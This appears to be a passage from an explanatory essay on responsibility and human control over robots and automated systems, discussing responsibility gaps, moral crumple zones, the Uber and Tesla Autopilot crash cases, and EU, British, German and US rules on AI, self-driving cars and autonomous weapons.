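Designers tend to know more about the machine and operators more about the situation, so it is more useful to ask who is usually right when they disagree than who is better informed. Suppose a collision avoidance system correctly chooses between climbing and descending 99% of the time, pilots do so 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 10,000 emergencies they would disagree 590 times, and the pilots would be right in 95 of those cases, or 16%, so even very good pilots should normally follow the system.

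Now suppose that a sensor has failed, a warning light alerts the pilots, and the system is right only half the time without that sensor. The pilots would then be right in 95% of disagreements. The 737 MAX was supposed to have a warning for when its two sensors disagreed, but it didn't work on most of the planes, including Lion Air's. Operators can't use their judgment properly if designers hide the information they need to decide when to trust it.

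The stakes matter as well as the odds. Let p be the chance that the operator is right in a disagreement, K the harm from wrongly keeping a limit, and R the harm from wrongly removing it. Letting the operator lift the limit causes less expected harm if:

p × K > (1 − p) × R

If operators are right in only 16% of disagreements, their decision should prevail only when wrongly keeping the limit is more than five times as harmful as wrongly removing it.

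Speed is a good reason to let the machine act first, but a weaker reason to let it keep control. Lucy couldn't have avoided a wreck she hadn't seen, so her car had to swerve without her approval. Afterwards she had time to think, and she was driving again. MCAS kept intervening for minutes while the pilots counteracted it, which was their only way to signal that it was wrong.

Legitimate authority matters most when people disagree about values. Knowing how to build a car doesn't entitle its designers to decide what John owes to strangers, nor does owning the car entitle John to decide. A legislature has a better claim to decide, so his car's behaviour is easier to defend if it enforces a duty the law already imposes. But a legislature can't know that this particular driver has an injured child in the back, which is a reason to allow exceptions.

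People who would be harmed by a wrong decision also have a claim to influence it, but they are often neither designers nor operators. Pilots face the same danger as their passengers, whereas a drone's programmer and its remote operator are usually both far from the people below. In the Anthropic dispute, soldiers might be harmed if software stopped working in battle, and civilians might be harmed if an unreliable weapon kept firing. Operators have the strongest claim to override a limit when they are risking only themselves.

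The surgeon should be able to lift the limit around the artery. She can see the bleeding, the patient has agreed to rely on her judgment, and he may die if she can't reach it. The designers can reasonably have the robot ask for confirmation and restore the limit once the bleeding stops. A lorry's speed limiter is different, because drivers who want to exceed it are usually in a hurry, and the people they might hit haven't agreed to the risk. If a legislature requires the limiter, it should stay on, and drivers should know about it before they pull out to overtake.

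## Who is responsible when a robot does harm?

Suppose the surgeon lifts the limit around the bleeding artery, and the robot's arm jerks and tears the artery open. The patient dies. The arm caused the death, but the designers built it and the surgeon let it near the artery. Whether any of them is responsible depends partly on what "responsible" means.

### Causes, blame and legal duties

Miller distinguishes causal, moral and institutional responsibility. A volcano or a robot can be causally responsible for a death, but only people can be morally responsible for one. Institutional responsibility, which includes legal responsibility, comes with a person's role. If the hospital's rules make the surgeon answerable for everything the robot does, she is institutionally responsible for this death even if she couldn't have known that the arm was faulty.

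The law usually requires more control for criminal guilt than for some kinds of civil liability. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some civil liability requires only a fairly simple causal connection to the harm, while criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A court might therefore order the robot's maker to pay the patient's family even if nobody had committed a crime.

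Responsibility can also concern the future. An engineer who services the robot has a duty to inspect the arm every month. Miller calls this prospective responsibility. If the engineer skips an inspection, he is retrospectively responsible for skipping it. People can also be retrospectively responsible for things that went well, so this kind of responsibility doesn't always mean blame.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) say in *Artificial agents* that people are to blame for a harm only if they can respond to moral considerations, caused the harm, and knew or should have known what they were doing. Even then, they may have a justification or an excuse. The surgeon has a justification, because she was trying to stop the patient bleeding to death, and an excuse, because nobody had told her about the fault.

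### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn make it impossible to assign blame in the usual way. If a lift falls because its cable was too thin, the maker is to blame, and if it falls because somebody overloaded it, that person is. But a robot that changes its own behaviour as it gains experience may do something that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. The argument goes roughly like this:

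1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it.
2. Nobody has enough control over what a learning robot does.
3. The robot isn't a moral agent, so nobody can fairly blame it either.
4. Therefore, when such a robot does harm, there is nobody to blame.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. If the programmers warned the army that the weapon might choose the wrong target, it seems unfair to blame them when it does. It also seems unfair to blame the commander if the weapon really chooses its own targets. Punishing the weapon would be pointless, since it can't suffer. Sparrow thought a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that armies shouldn't use these weapons. Matthias drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that "we cannot do without such systems".

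GIGA repeats much of the argument in 2026. Programmers can't predict how a learning weapon will change, commanders don't understand how it reaches its decisions, and manufacturers may know little about where armies use it. The argument is most convincing for weapons that keep learning in the field. GIGA acknowledges that an army can in principle properly review a weapon that stops learning before deployment.

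Premise 2 also gives designers and commanders only a weak excuse, because they may have known that the robot was unpredictable even if they couldn't have predicted what it would do. Miller argues that authorities who knew or should have known this and deployed the weapon anyway are morally responsible for the unjust harm that follows. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Like the man in Wood's example who fires a gun into the air, they are to blame for taking the risk, even though they didn't choose the victim.

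This reply doesn't cover every case. Suppose a hospital robot that its makers tested thoroughly works safely for years, then injures a patient in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The makers knew it carried some risk, as any machine does, but the risk was reasonable to take. If anything creates a responsibility gap, a case like this does.

### Is there really a gap?

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny that such cases contain a responsibility gap, which they define as a situation where a machine has done something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed. They consider this incoherent because if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can't be a reason to do something impossible. They conclude that either somebody is to blame or blame isn't fitting.

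Someone who believes in responsibility gaps could avoid the contradiction by defining them differently. Johannes Himmelreich says roughly that there is a gap when nobody is responsible for what a machine did, but a human who had done the same thing would have been. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that a machine that can't respond to moral reasons should be compared to a young child, not an adult, and nobody thinks there is a responsibility gap when a small child breaks a vase. That seems right for a broken vase, but if an army gave the child a rifle, people would want to know who had handed it over.

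Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would agree, because they think most apparent responsibility gaps disappear once people look beyond a machine's operators to its "enablers", who include designers, manufacturers and regulators. In one of their examples, a machine injures a factory worker because safety officers and managers failed to put essential precautions in place. The people running the factory that day have an excuse, but the officers and managers are indirectly to blame. Similarly, if a company uses a robot to do its dirty work so that nobody will be to blame, the company is to blame for arranging this.

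In the remaining cases, they say, nobody did anything wrong and the harm was an accident. That is probably the right verdict on the hospital robot, but it may not satisfy the patient's family, who may want an explanation and a promise that it won't happen again. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* argues that there are gaps in several forms of responsibility, and criticises both people who dismiss the whole problem and people who think it can't be solved. Somebody should still have to explain the injury, even if no one is to blame for it.

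People can also easily confuse having nobody to blame with not knowing who is to blame. When a robot is complicated, the person whose mistake led to the harm may exist but be very hard to find.

### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is what they call a control gap. An agent has one if its control falls short of the moral control it should have or, if it is a machine, should imitate. They compare a drunk driver with a sober one who crashes because the sun is in her eyes. The drunk driver exposed others to an unacceptable risk from the moment he set off. Because the sober driver didn't, her crash may be nobody's fault, even if the harm is terrible.

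A robot has a control gap if it exposes people to more risk than is morally acceptable for that kind of machine. The acceptable risk may be lower than for humans, because people forgive some weaknesses in humans that they wouldn't forgive in a machine. A driverless car that can't recognise a closed lane has a control gap on the freeway even if it hits nobody. The enablers have a duty to close the gap by improving the car or keeping it off the freeway.

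Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argued that machines should present a morally acceptable level of risk. This is more useful than waiting for a death and then looking for someone to blame, but people disagree about how much risk is acceptable. A maker might say that its cars are acceptable if they kill fewer people than human drivers do. A cyclist might reply that the maker could have prevented her injury with a cheap sensor, and both could be right.

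### Responsibility that people share

Miller thinks the idea of collective responsibility can help with apparent gaps in responsibility. On his account, people who act together towards a common end are each responsible for their own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the result. He doesn't mean that the group has some guilt that none of its members has.

He imagines a soldier who reports that a man seems to be burying a bomb. Analysts in a drone crew study close-up video and correctly conclude that he is. The crew's commander gives the order, and the operator fires. The soldier, the analysts, the commander and the operator share moral responsibility for killing the man, although the army might hold only the commander institutionally responsible. If the man had been mending a drain and the analysts had been careless, the operator couldn't escape all responsibility just by saying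 that identifying the man was somebody else's job. The operator might have a good excuse, though, if he had no reason to doubt the analysts.

This works well for a crew that acts together within a few minutes. It is less clear that an engineer who wrote image-recognition software five years earlier shares a goal with them, particularly if she wrote it to find survivors after earthquakes. If she concealed a dangerous fault, she may still be to blame, but only for her own conduct.

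Miller also proposes closing responsibility gaps by redesigning roles. Suppose an army requires a named officer to read a weapon's failure records before each launch and to refuse the launch if they look bad. If she doesn't read them, she has failed in a duty that didn't exist before the army created the post. He would also allow courts to hold a whole unit criminally liable for some very bad results and to punish commanders more heavily than their subordinates.

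Making an officer responsible in advance for harm done by a robot can work if the officer has the records, the time to read them and the power to refuse. Without these, the army has only decided whom to blame.

### When knowledge and responsibility come apart

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which a weapon's programmers know its limits very well but don't feel responsible for how anyone uses it, and assume the commanders will take care of that. The commanders accept that responsibility, but they overestimate the weapon because they have too little training or experience with it.

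Suppose the weapon sometimes mistakes tractors for tanks. The programmers have seen this happen in tests, and the commander has promised to answer for every shot. She sends the weapon over farmland and it kills a farmer. The tracing condition requires at least one person to be in a position to understand both the machine and their own answerability for it, and nobody here meets it. Combining the programmers' knowledge with the commander's sense of duty doesn't help, because the commander, who would have stopped the attack, didn't know she had a reason to.

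Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this is arguably a responsibility gap. It is certainly a failure of control, but that doesn't show that everyone is blameless. The programmers could have told the commander about the tractors, and she could have asked what the weapon tended to get wrong. If either should have done so, somebody is to blame.

Commanders face a serious difficulty in finding out enough about such a weapon before using it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list questions that Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, thinks a general would have to consider first, including whether the weapon can operate within the law in that place, whether an enemy could take over its software, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, and how well its operators are trained. No general could investigate all this personally before each mission, so other people have to do much of the work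 and give the general an honest summary.

Users must check that a system will let them do what they ought to do, or have someone check it for them. Van den Hoven calls this duty a "meta-task". For example, a pilot's task is to avoid collisions, and the pilot's meta-task is to check beforehand that the aircraft will make this possible. Designers, in turn, must not make such checks impossible or unduly difficult.

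The pilots of the Lion Air 737 MAX couldn't have learned about MCAS from their manual, because Boeing had left it out. They didn't neglect their meta-task, since Boeing had prevented them from carrying it out. A brief mention deep in the manual, without an explanation of what a faulty sensor could make MCAS do, would have been only slightly better. A one-page list of the vehicles that the anti-tank weapon confuses with tanks would be more useful to the commander than a complete copy of its software.

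Checking a robot is pointless for an operator who can't act on the result. An employee who finds that a robot gives her too little time to intervene may have to choose between operating it anyway and losing her job. If she operates it and somebody dies, her employer shouldn't be able to say that she accepted the risk.

### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the system's reputation at the person's expense.

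In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), David Abbink, a professor of human-robot interaction at Delft, says that engineers automate whatever they can and leave the user to deal with whatever the system can't handle. The user therefore mostly handles emergencies, often with very little warning.

Some operators could easily have prevented the harm and deserve much of the blame for it, so being blamed doesn't by itself make someone a moral crumple zone. Assigning responsibility requires looking at what the operator could have done and who decided how much they could do.

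### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then sometimes as a bicycle and sometimes as an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

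The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before reacting in such a situation, because it worried that false alarms would cause sudden braking. The car travelled about 19 metres during that second. It sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond.

Uber's other decisions mattered too. It had the Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. A few months before the crash, it had reduced the crew in each test car from two people to one, so Vasquez had nobody beside her who might have noticed that she wasn't watching the road. The investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little to make sure its operators paid attention.

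Vasquez had been looking down for most of the last few seconds before the crash. A television programme was streaming on her phone, although her lawyers said she was only listening to it. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. They named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and supervision among the contributing factors.

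In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family out of court.

Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. The alert gave her no useful warning, but watching the road was her job, and she didn't need an alert to do it. She had real control and failed to use it. But Uber had given one person a monotonous task that people are known to do badly, and had then removed or disabled several safeguards that might have protected Herzberg when that person failed. It seems fair to blame Vasquez, but much less fair that only she was prosecuted.

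It is easier to prove that one woman wasn't watching the road than that a particular engineer or manager was criminally negligent, so the outcome doesn't show that the prosecutors thought Uber had behaved well. But if cases regularly end this way, the person with the least influence over the design will face the most legal danger.

### Whom do people blame?

Experiments suggest that the public may be inclined to make the same choice. In a 2020 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues, people read about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants put more of the blame on that driver, whether human or machine. But when a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

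Awad and colleagues worried that the public would react too weakly to faulty automation, and that juries would therefore put too little pressure on carmakers. But their participants read short descriptions, while a jury may hear weeks of evidence about how a car works.

Abbink describes simulation studies at Delft in which people still said that the driver was responsible even when they knew that this wasn't reasonable. This suggests that not realising how hard it is to take over from automation doesn't fully explain why people blame drivers. Telling jurors about slow reactions and wandering attention may therefore not be enough to change their verdict.

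Drivers may also feel responsible just because somebody has told them they are, as the participants in George and colleagues' study apparently did. An operator's apology after a crash therefore isn't good evidence that the maker was blameless.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went past a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who had been standing with her beside the Tahoe.

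McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides's family, who also sued Tesla. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three features it lacked: a restriction preventing drivers from using Autopilot on roads like this one, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

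In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) says the verdict suggests the jury accepted the arguments about where Autopilot worked and how it monitored drivers. The jury also awarded punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

| Part of the verdict | Amount |
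|---|---|
| Compensation for both victims' losses | $129 million |
| McGee's 67% of the compensation | about $86.4 million |
| Tesla's 33% of the compensation | about $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla alone | $200 million |
| Total for Tesla to pay | about $242.6 million |

Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025) reports that McGee doesn't have to pay his share of the verdict because he wasn't a defendant in this trial. Tesla, which the jury found one-third responsible, has to pay about 74% of the total award.

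The 33% and the $200 million aren't necessarily inconsistent, because the 33% measures Tesla's part in this crash, while the $200 million is a punishment for how the company behaved. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury held the driver mainly responsible and that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. If Tesla did nothing reprehensible, that would be a good reason to cancel the punishment. The driver's greater responsibility isn't a good reason, because a company can behave recklessly even if a customer behaves worse.

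Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict. It said that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Bloom refused in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and ruled that the evidence "more than supports" the jury's decision.

Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July. They want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. Punitive damages would then be capped at about $128 million, reducing the total to about $170 million. The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

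The Chamber makes the best case for Tesla in its brief. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. The Chamber says that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that braking for hazards outside the lane might have made cars stop for things that weren't there. If McGee would have crashed in the same way without Autopilot, Tesla's design made no difference.

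But McGee might not have bent down for his phone if he hadn't been relying on Autopilot. A camera might have caught him looking away, and Tesla could have kept Autopilot off roads it wasn't designed for. Only Tesla could make these decisions, and they affected every car it sold. Still, McGee had full control of the accelerator and could have left the phone on the floor. He was much less of a moral crumple zone than a driver whose car swerves without warning. A verdict that gives most of the responsibility to him and a substantial part to Tesla seems reasonable, although nobody can say exactly why Tesla's share should be 33% rather than 25% or 45%.

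The victims here were bystanders, but Marquette Law School points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. If a driver's family sued and the jury divided responsibility the same way, Tesla would pay them nothing in most states for the same mistakes, because the driver was more to blame than the company.

### Matching blame to control

Blaming people for harm they couldn't have prevented is unfair, and it does little to prevent the next accident because it puts pressure on the wrong person. This suggests that people deserve blame for a robot's harm only to the extent that they could have prevented it by doing what they reasonably should have done, at the time or earlier. Earlier failures count because otherwise people could escape blame by giving up control, as a drunk driver does, or by never acquiring the control they should have had.

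One way to apply the rule is to ask how much less likely the harm would have been if each person had acted properly. Suppose a robot's supervisor has two seconds to prevent a certain kind of accident. Attentive supervisors manage this 20% of the time, and a cheap sensor that the maker left out would have prevented 90% of such accidents. If the supervisor wasn't watching, she gave up a 20% chance of preventing the accident, while the maker gave up a 90% chance by leaving out the sensor. She did something wrong, but most of the blame belongs to the maker.

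These figures add up to 110% because blame isn't a fixed quantity to be divided. If two people could each have prevented a death with certainty, each may be fully to blame, and neither is less to blame because of the other. Courts have to divide compensation so that it adds up to 100%, which makes it look as though any blame for the driver must reduce the maker's.

The rule is hard to apply when nobody knows what would have happened otherwise, and the maker often has most of the evidence. Electrek reports that in the *Benavides* case, an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the victims' side didn't exist, and that the judge sanctioned the company. If a maker has lost or hidden records, it seems fair to assume that the records wouldn't have helped its case.

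It is also hard to say how much control people have over their own attention. Vasquez could have looked up at any moment, but if a company gives a hundred people her job, it can be fairly sure that some of them will look away. Anyone who looks away can be to blame for it, but the company is also to blame for relying on everyone to keep watching.

Large organisations raise another problem, because fifty engineers may each make a small, excusable misjudgement and together cause a death. None of them could have prevented much alone. A manager whose job was to review the whole design might have prevented the death, and if the company had no such manager, its directors may be to blame for that.

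Sometimes nobody is to blame under the rule. The hospital robot's injured patient may still need care for decades, and the law can make the maker or the hospital pay for it without finding that either did anything wrong.

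## What do laws require of those who make robots and those who use them?

The law can make a robot's maker or owner pay for an injury that was nobody's fault, but most rules about robots concern what people must do before anyone gets hurt. Few of these rules mention meaningful human control, but the duties they assign show whom legislators expected to prevent harm.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that is a product or a safety component of one, if EU law already requires an outside body to assess that product. A surgical robot that plans its own stitches would almost certainly qualify. The Act does not cover systems built only for military use, and cars come under separate rules on vehicle approval.

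The Act calls the maker the "provider" and whoever uses the system professionally the "deployer". Confusingly, it also uses "operator" for both of them and for importers and distributors, but not for the surgeon at the console.

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build in oversight measures where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the stitching robot, a five-second pause before each stitch would be a built-in measure, while the hospital would carry out a rule that each surgeon supervises only one patient at a time. The provider has to identify both kinds of measure before selling the robot, so the designers largely decide what the operator does as well as what the machine does.

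The people overseeing the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The Act requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives providers some room to argue about what they must do. Awareness of automation bias is a weak protection, since a surgeon who knows about it may still have nothing to compare the robot's plan with. Neither Article 14 nor the article on deployers requires anyone to measure how many of the machine's mistakes its overseers catch.

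Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The hospital must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor how the system works and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and tell the provider. If it has the software substantially modified, it takes on the provider's duties too.

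This list resembles McDermid's conditions for overriding a machine, but it adds authority and leaves out time. Suppose the hospital asks a surgeon to supervise two operations at once. If the instructions forbid this, the hospital has broken Article 26. If the provider never considered the possibility, a lawyer would have to argue that "support" includes time, or that Article 14 required the provider to consider it.

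None of these requirements apply to the surgical robot yet. The Act originally set them to take effect on 2 August 2026 for most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. They also agreed to regulate AI in machinery through the EU's machinery rules instead of directly through the AI Act.

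### Machines that need a supervisor

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers factory robots and machines that drive themselves around a site, and its safety requirements apply to the maker.

Some legal requirements directly impose control by design. If a machine's behaviour evolves as it learns, its control system must keep it within its defined task and permitted movement space. The maker must also ensure that the machine can be corrected at any time to keep it safe.

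Other rules concern the person supervising the machine. A self-driving machine, such as a robot that carries medicines through a hospital, must have a supervisory function where this is relevant to its use. This function lets the supervisor stop or start the machine remotely, or move it to a safe position. The machine must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of what it is doing and an alert when something dangerous is happening or about to happen. It must be unable to operate when the supervisory function isn't active.

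That last requirement is good because it doesn't depend on anyone remembering a rule in the manual. But it doesn't ensure that anyone is watching the screen. The maker has to provide the supervisory function, but whether the hospital has to have someone watch the screen depends on other law, mainly employers' general duties to keep workplaces safe.

### Who pays when a product is defective

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A robot that a hospital buys in November 2026 stays under the 1985 rules, even if it injures somebody in 2030.

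Like the old directive, the new one makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless, but it fits robots much better. It treats software as a product. Courts judging whether a robot was defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after it was sold. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by its updates, or by the lack of updates needed to keep the product safe, if these were within its control.

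Victims often can't prove what went wrong inside a complicated machine. If a victim makes a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker doesn't, the court must presume the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The maker can rebut these presumptions.

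The directive also lets a victim claim full compensation from the maker when an inattentive operator was partly to blame. Suppose a crash causes a bystander €900,000 in losses, and a court finds the driver two-thirds responsible and a defect in the car one-third. She can claim the whole €900,000 from the maker, which may then try to recover €600,000 from the driver. Under the Florida verdict on Tesla's Autopilot, by contrast, the company owed only its own third of the victims' compensation. If the injured person is the inattentive driver, however, a court applying the directive may reduce or refuse the award.

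This gives makers a strong reason to design for operators who look away, because they can no longer shift most of the damages to a driver who can't pay them. It puts much less pressure on deployers. A patient who blames the hospital for careless supervision has to rely on national law, which varies by country. The Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made such claims easier in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

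### Britain's authorised companies

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in moving responsibility from the user to a company. Parliament passed it in May 2024, and the government plans to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

To count as self-driving, a car must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. It travels autonomously only if its equipment is controlling it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A company therefore can't sell a car as self-driving while relying on the driver to catch the car's mistakes. Ministers have to set out the safety standard in more detail, and it must be at least that of a careful and competent human driver.

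Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its maker or the developer of its software. This company has general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to meet the test after it is sold. The regulator can fine the company, order it to fix a problem, or suspend the authorisation. Managers can go to prison for withholding safety information from the regulator or providing false information, and for longer if somebody dies as a result.

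While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and can't be guilty of an offence that arises from how it drives. If the car runs a red light, the company is responsible. The user-in-charge must still have insurance, keep children in seat belts and be fit to drive.

Fitness matters because some cars will prompt the user to take over. The company has to show that such a car gives people enough time and copes safely if they don't respond. When that time runs out, the immunity ends and the user is legally the driver, even if they haven't yet worked out what is happening on the road. Drivers vary widely in how quickly they can take over, so if regulators require only a short wait, they would recreate the moral crumple zone that the Act otherwise removes.

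The immunity wouldn't have protected Rafaela Vasquez, the test driver in the Uber crash. Her job was to monitor the road and step in, so her car wasn't travelling autonomously under the British definition. Test drivers will keep the ordinary legal duties of a driver, including paying attention when the monitoring is dull because the machine nearly always works. Their employers may still be to blame for how they organise the monitoring, but the Act doesn't create an offence of dangerous driving for companies.

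Under a 2018 British law, the car's insurer compensates the victim first and can then claim against the maker, so the victim does not have to argue about software.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in July 2021 to allow driverless cars, but only in operating areas that the authorities have approved. Public officials therefore help determine the operational design domain.

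German law requires a self-driving car to have a human "technical supervisor". This person may be miles away and doesn't have to watch the car continuously. When the car meets something it can't handle, such as a lorry blocking a one-way street, it has to stop in a minimal-risk state, suggest a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough information to judge it. The supervisor then decides whether to approve the manoeuvre. The supervisor must also switch off the automated driving when the car signals that this is necessary.

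The law also requires the car to reject any order from the supervisor that would endanger somebody, and to put itself in a minimal-risk state. The car then waits, following neither the designers' plan nor the supervisor's. This is sensible where stopping is fairly safe, as it usually is on a city street, but less so on a level crossing.

The maker must assess the risks, show that the vehicle's systems are secure, and offer training. The vehicle's keeper, which may be a bus company, must maintain it and make sure somebody carries out the supervisor's duties. The keeper is also liable to people the vehicle injures, even if they don't prove fault, and must have insurance that covers the supervisor too.

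Britain also plans to license companies that run cars with nobody in charge on board, and to make them responsible for overseeing the journeys. The German statute specifies what an individual supervisor does, while the British one gives the broad responsibility to companies and leaves more of the detail to regulations. The German approach makes it easier to see who should have responded to a stranded car. But Germany's Road Traffic Act sets no maximum number of cars per supervisor. A supervisor with too many cars, like an operator with too many drones, will often be busy when one of them needs help. The delay matters less than it would for an armed drone, because the car is supposed to be waiting safely, but it may still matter to passengers stuck in a tunnel.

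### The Pentagon's directive

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The best-known national rule is the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an internal policy, not a law. The department can rewrite it, and a bystander can't sue anyone for breaking it.

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems dates from 2012, and the department revised it in January 2023. Garamone (2023) said in the department's own account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the directive's core remained unchanged. Breaking Defense found that it had grown from 15 pages to 24 without adding any major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

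The directive mainly requires designers to leave commanders and operators able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they decide whether to use force. Article 14 of the AI Act likewise gives designers a duty meant to let somebody else decide. Under the British Act, by contrast, the company has to make the car drive well without anybody's help.

Other parts of the directive do require the machine to enforce limits set by people. Tests must show that a weapon finishes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and that it breaks off or requests more input from an operator if it can't. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. The forces that use it need training and procedures on what its autonomy can and can't do. If the weapon's behaviour changes, for example through learning, the department must test it again.

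In the United States, three senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need, and Congress has since required the Defense Department to report such waivers.

The review mostly doesn't apply to "semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. Just Security gives an example of how uncertain this category is. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may then search for them one by one. If they may, the operator's selection covers vehicles that nobody has looked at since the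 formation broke up, which could include a tank from a different unit or a bulldozer.

Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous can also depend on its users' procedures. The Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but in 2023 the chief executive of its maker, Anduril, said an operator had to make the final decision on each target. An army could change that procedure without changing the drone.

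Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The directive is vague, and the American mission to the UN explained in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the situation. That is a fair point, since a missile defence system and a drone over a village shouldn't have the same rule. But a standard with no agreed content is hard to fail, and the department itself decides whether it has complied.

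The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the department until 3 September to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. According to CSIS, the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. Yearly reviews make sense for software that changes this fast, but they also create a yearly chance to loosen the rules. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the same order reversed several oversight requirements from the Biden administration, and that the department has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. Congress could write some of the rules into law. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

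### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own policy also requires legal reviews of new weapons.

The duty to review a weapon belongs to the state. A country that buys a drone abroad has to review it even if the maker's government already has, which is sensible because the buyer may plan to use it somewhere quite different. But reviewers depend heavily on the maker for test results. If the tests included tanks and cars but no tractors, the reviewers may not learn that the weapon confuses tractors with tanks.

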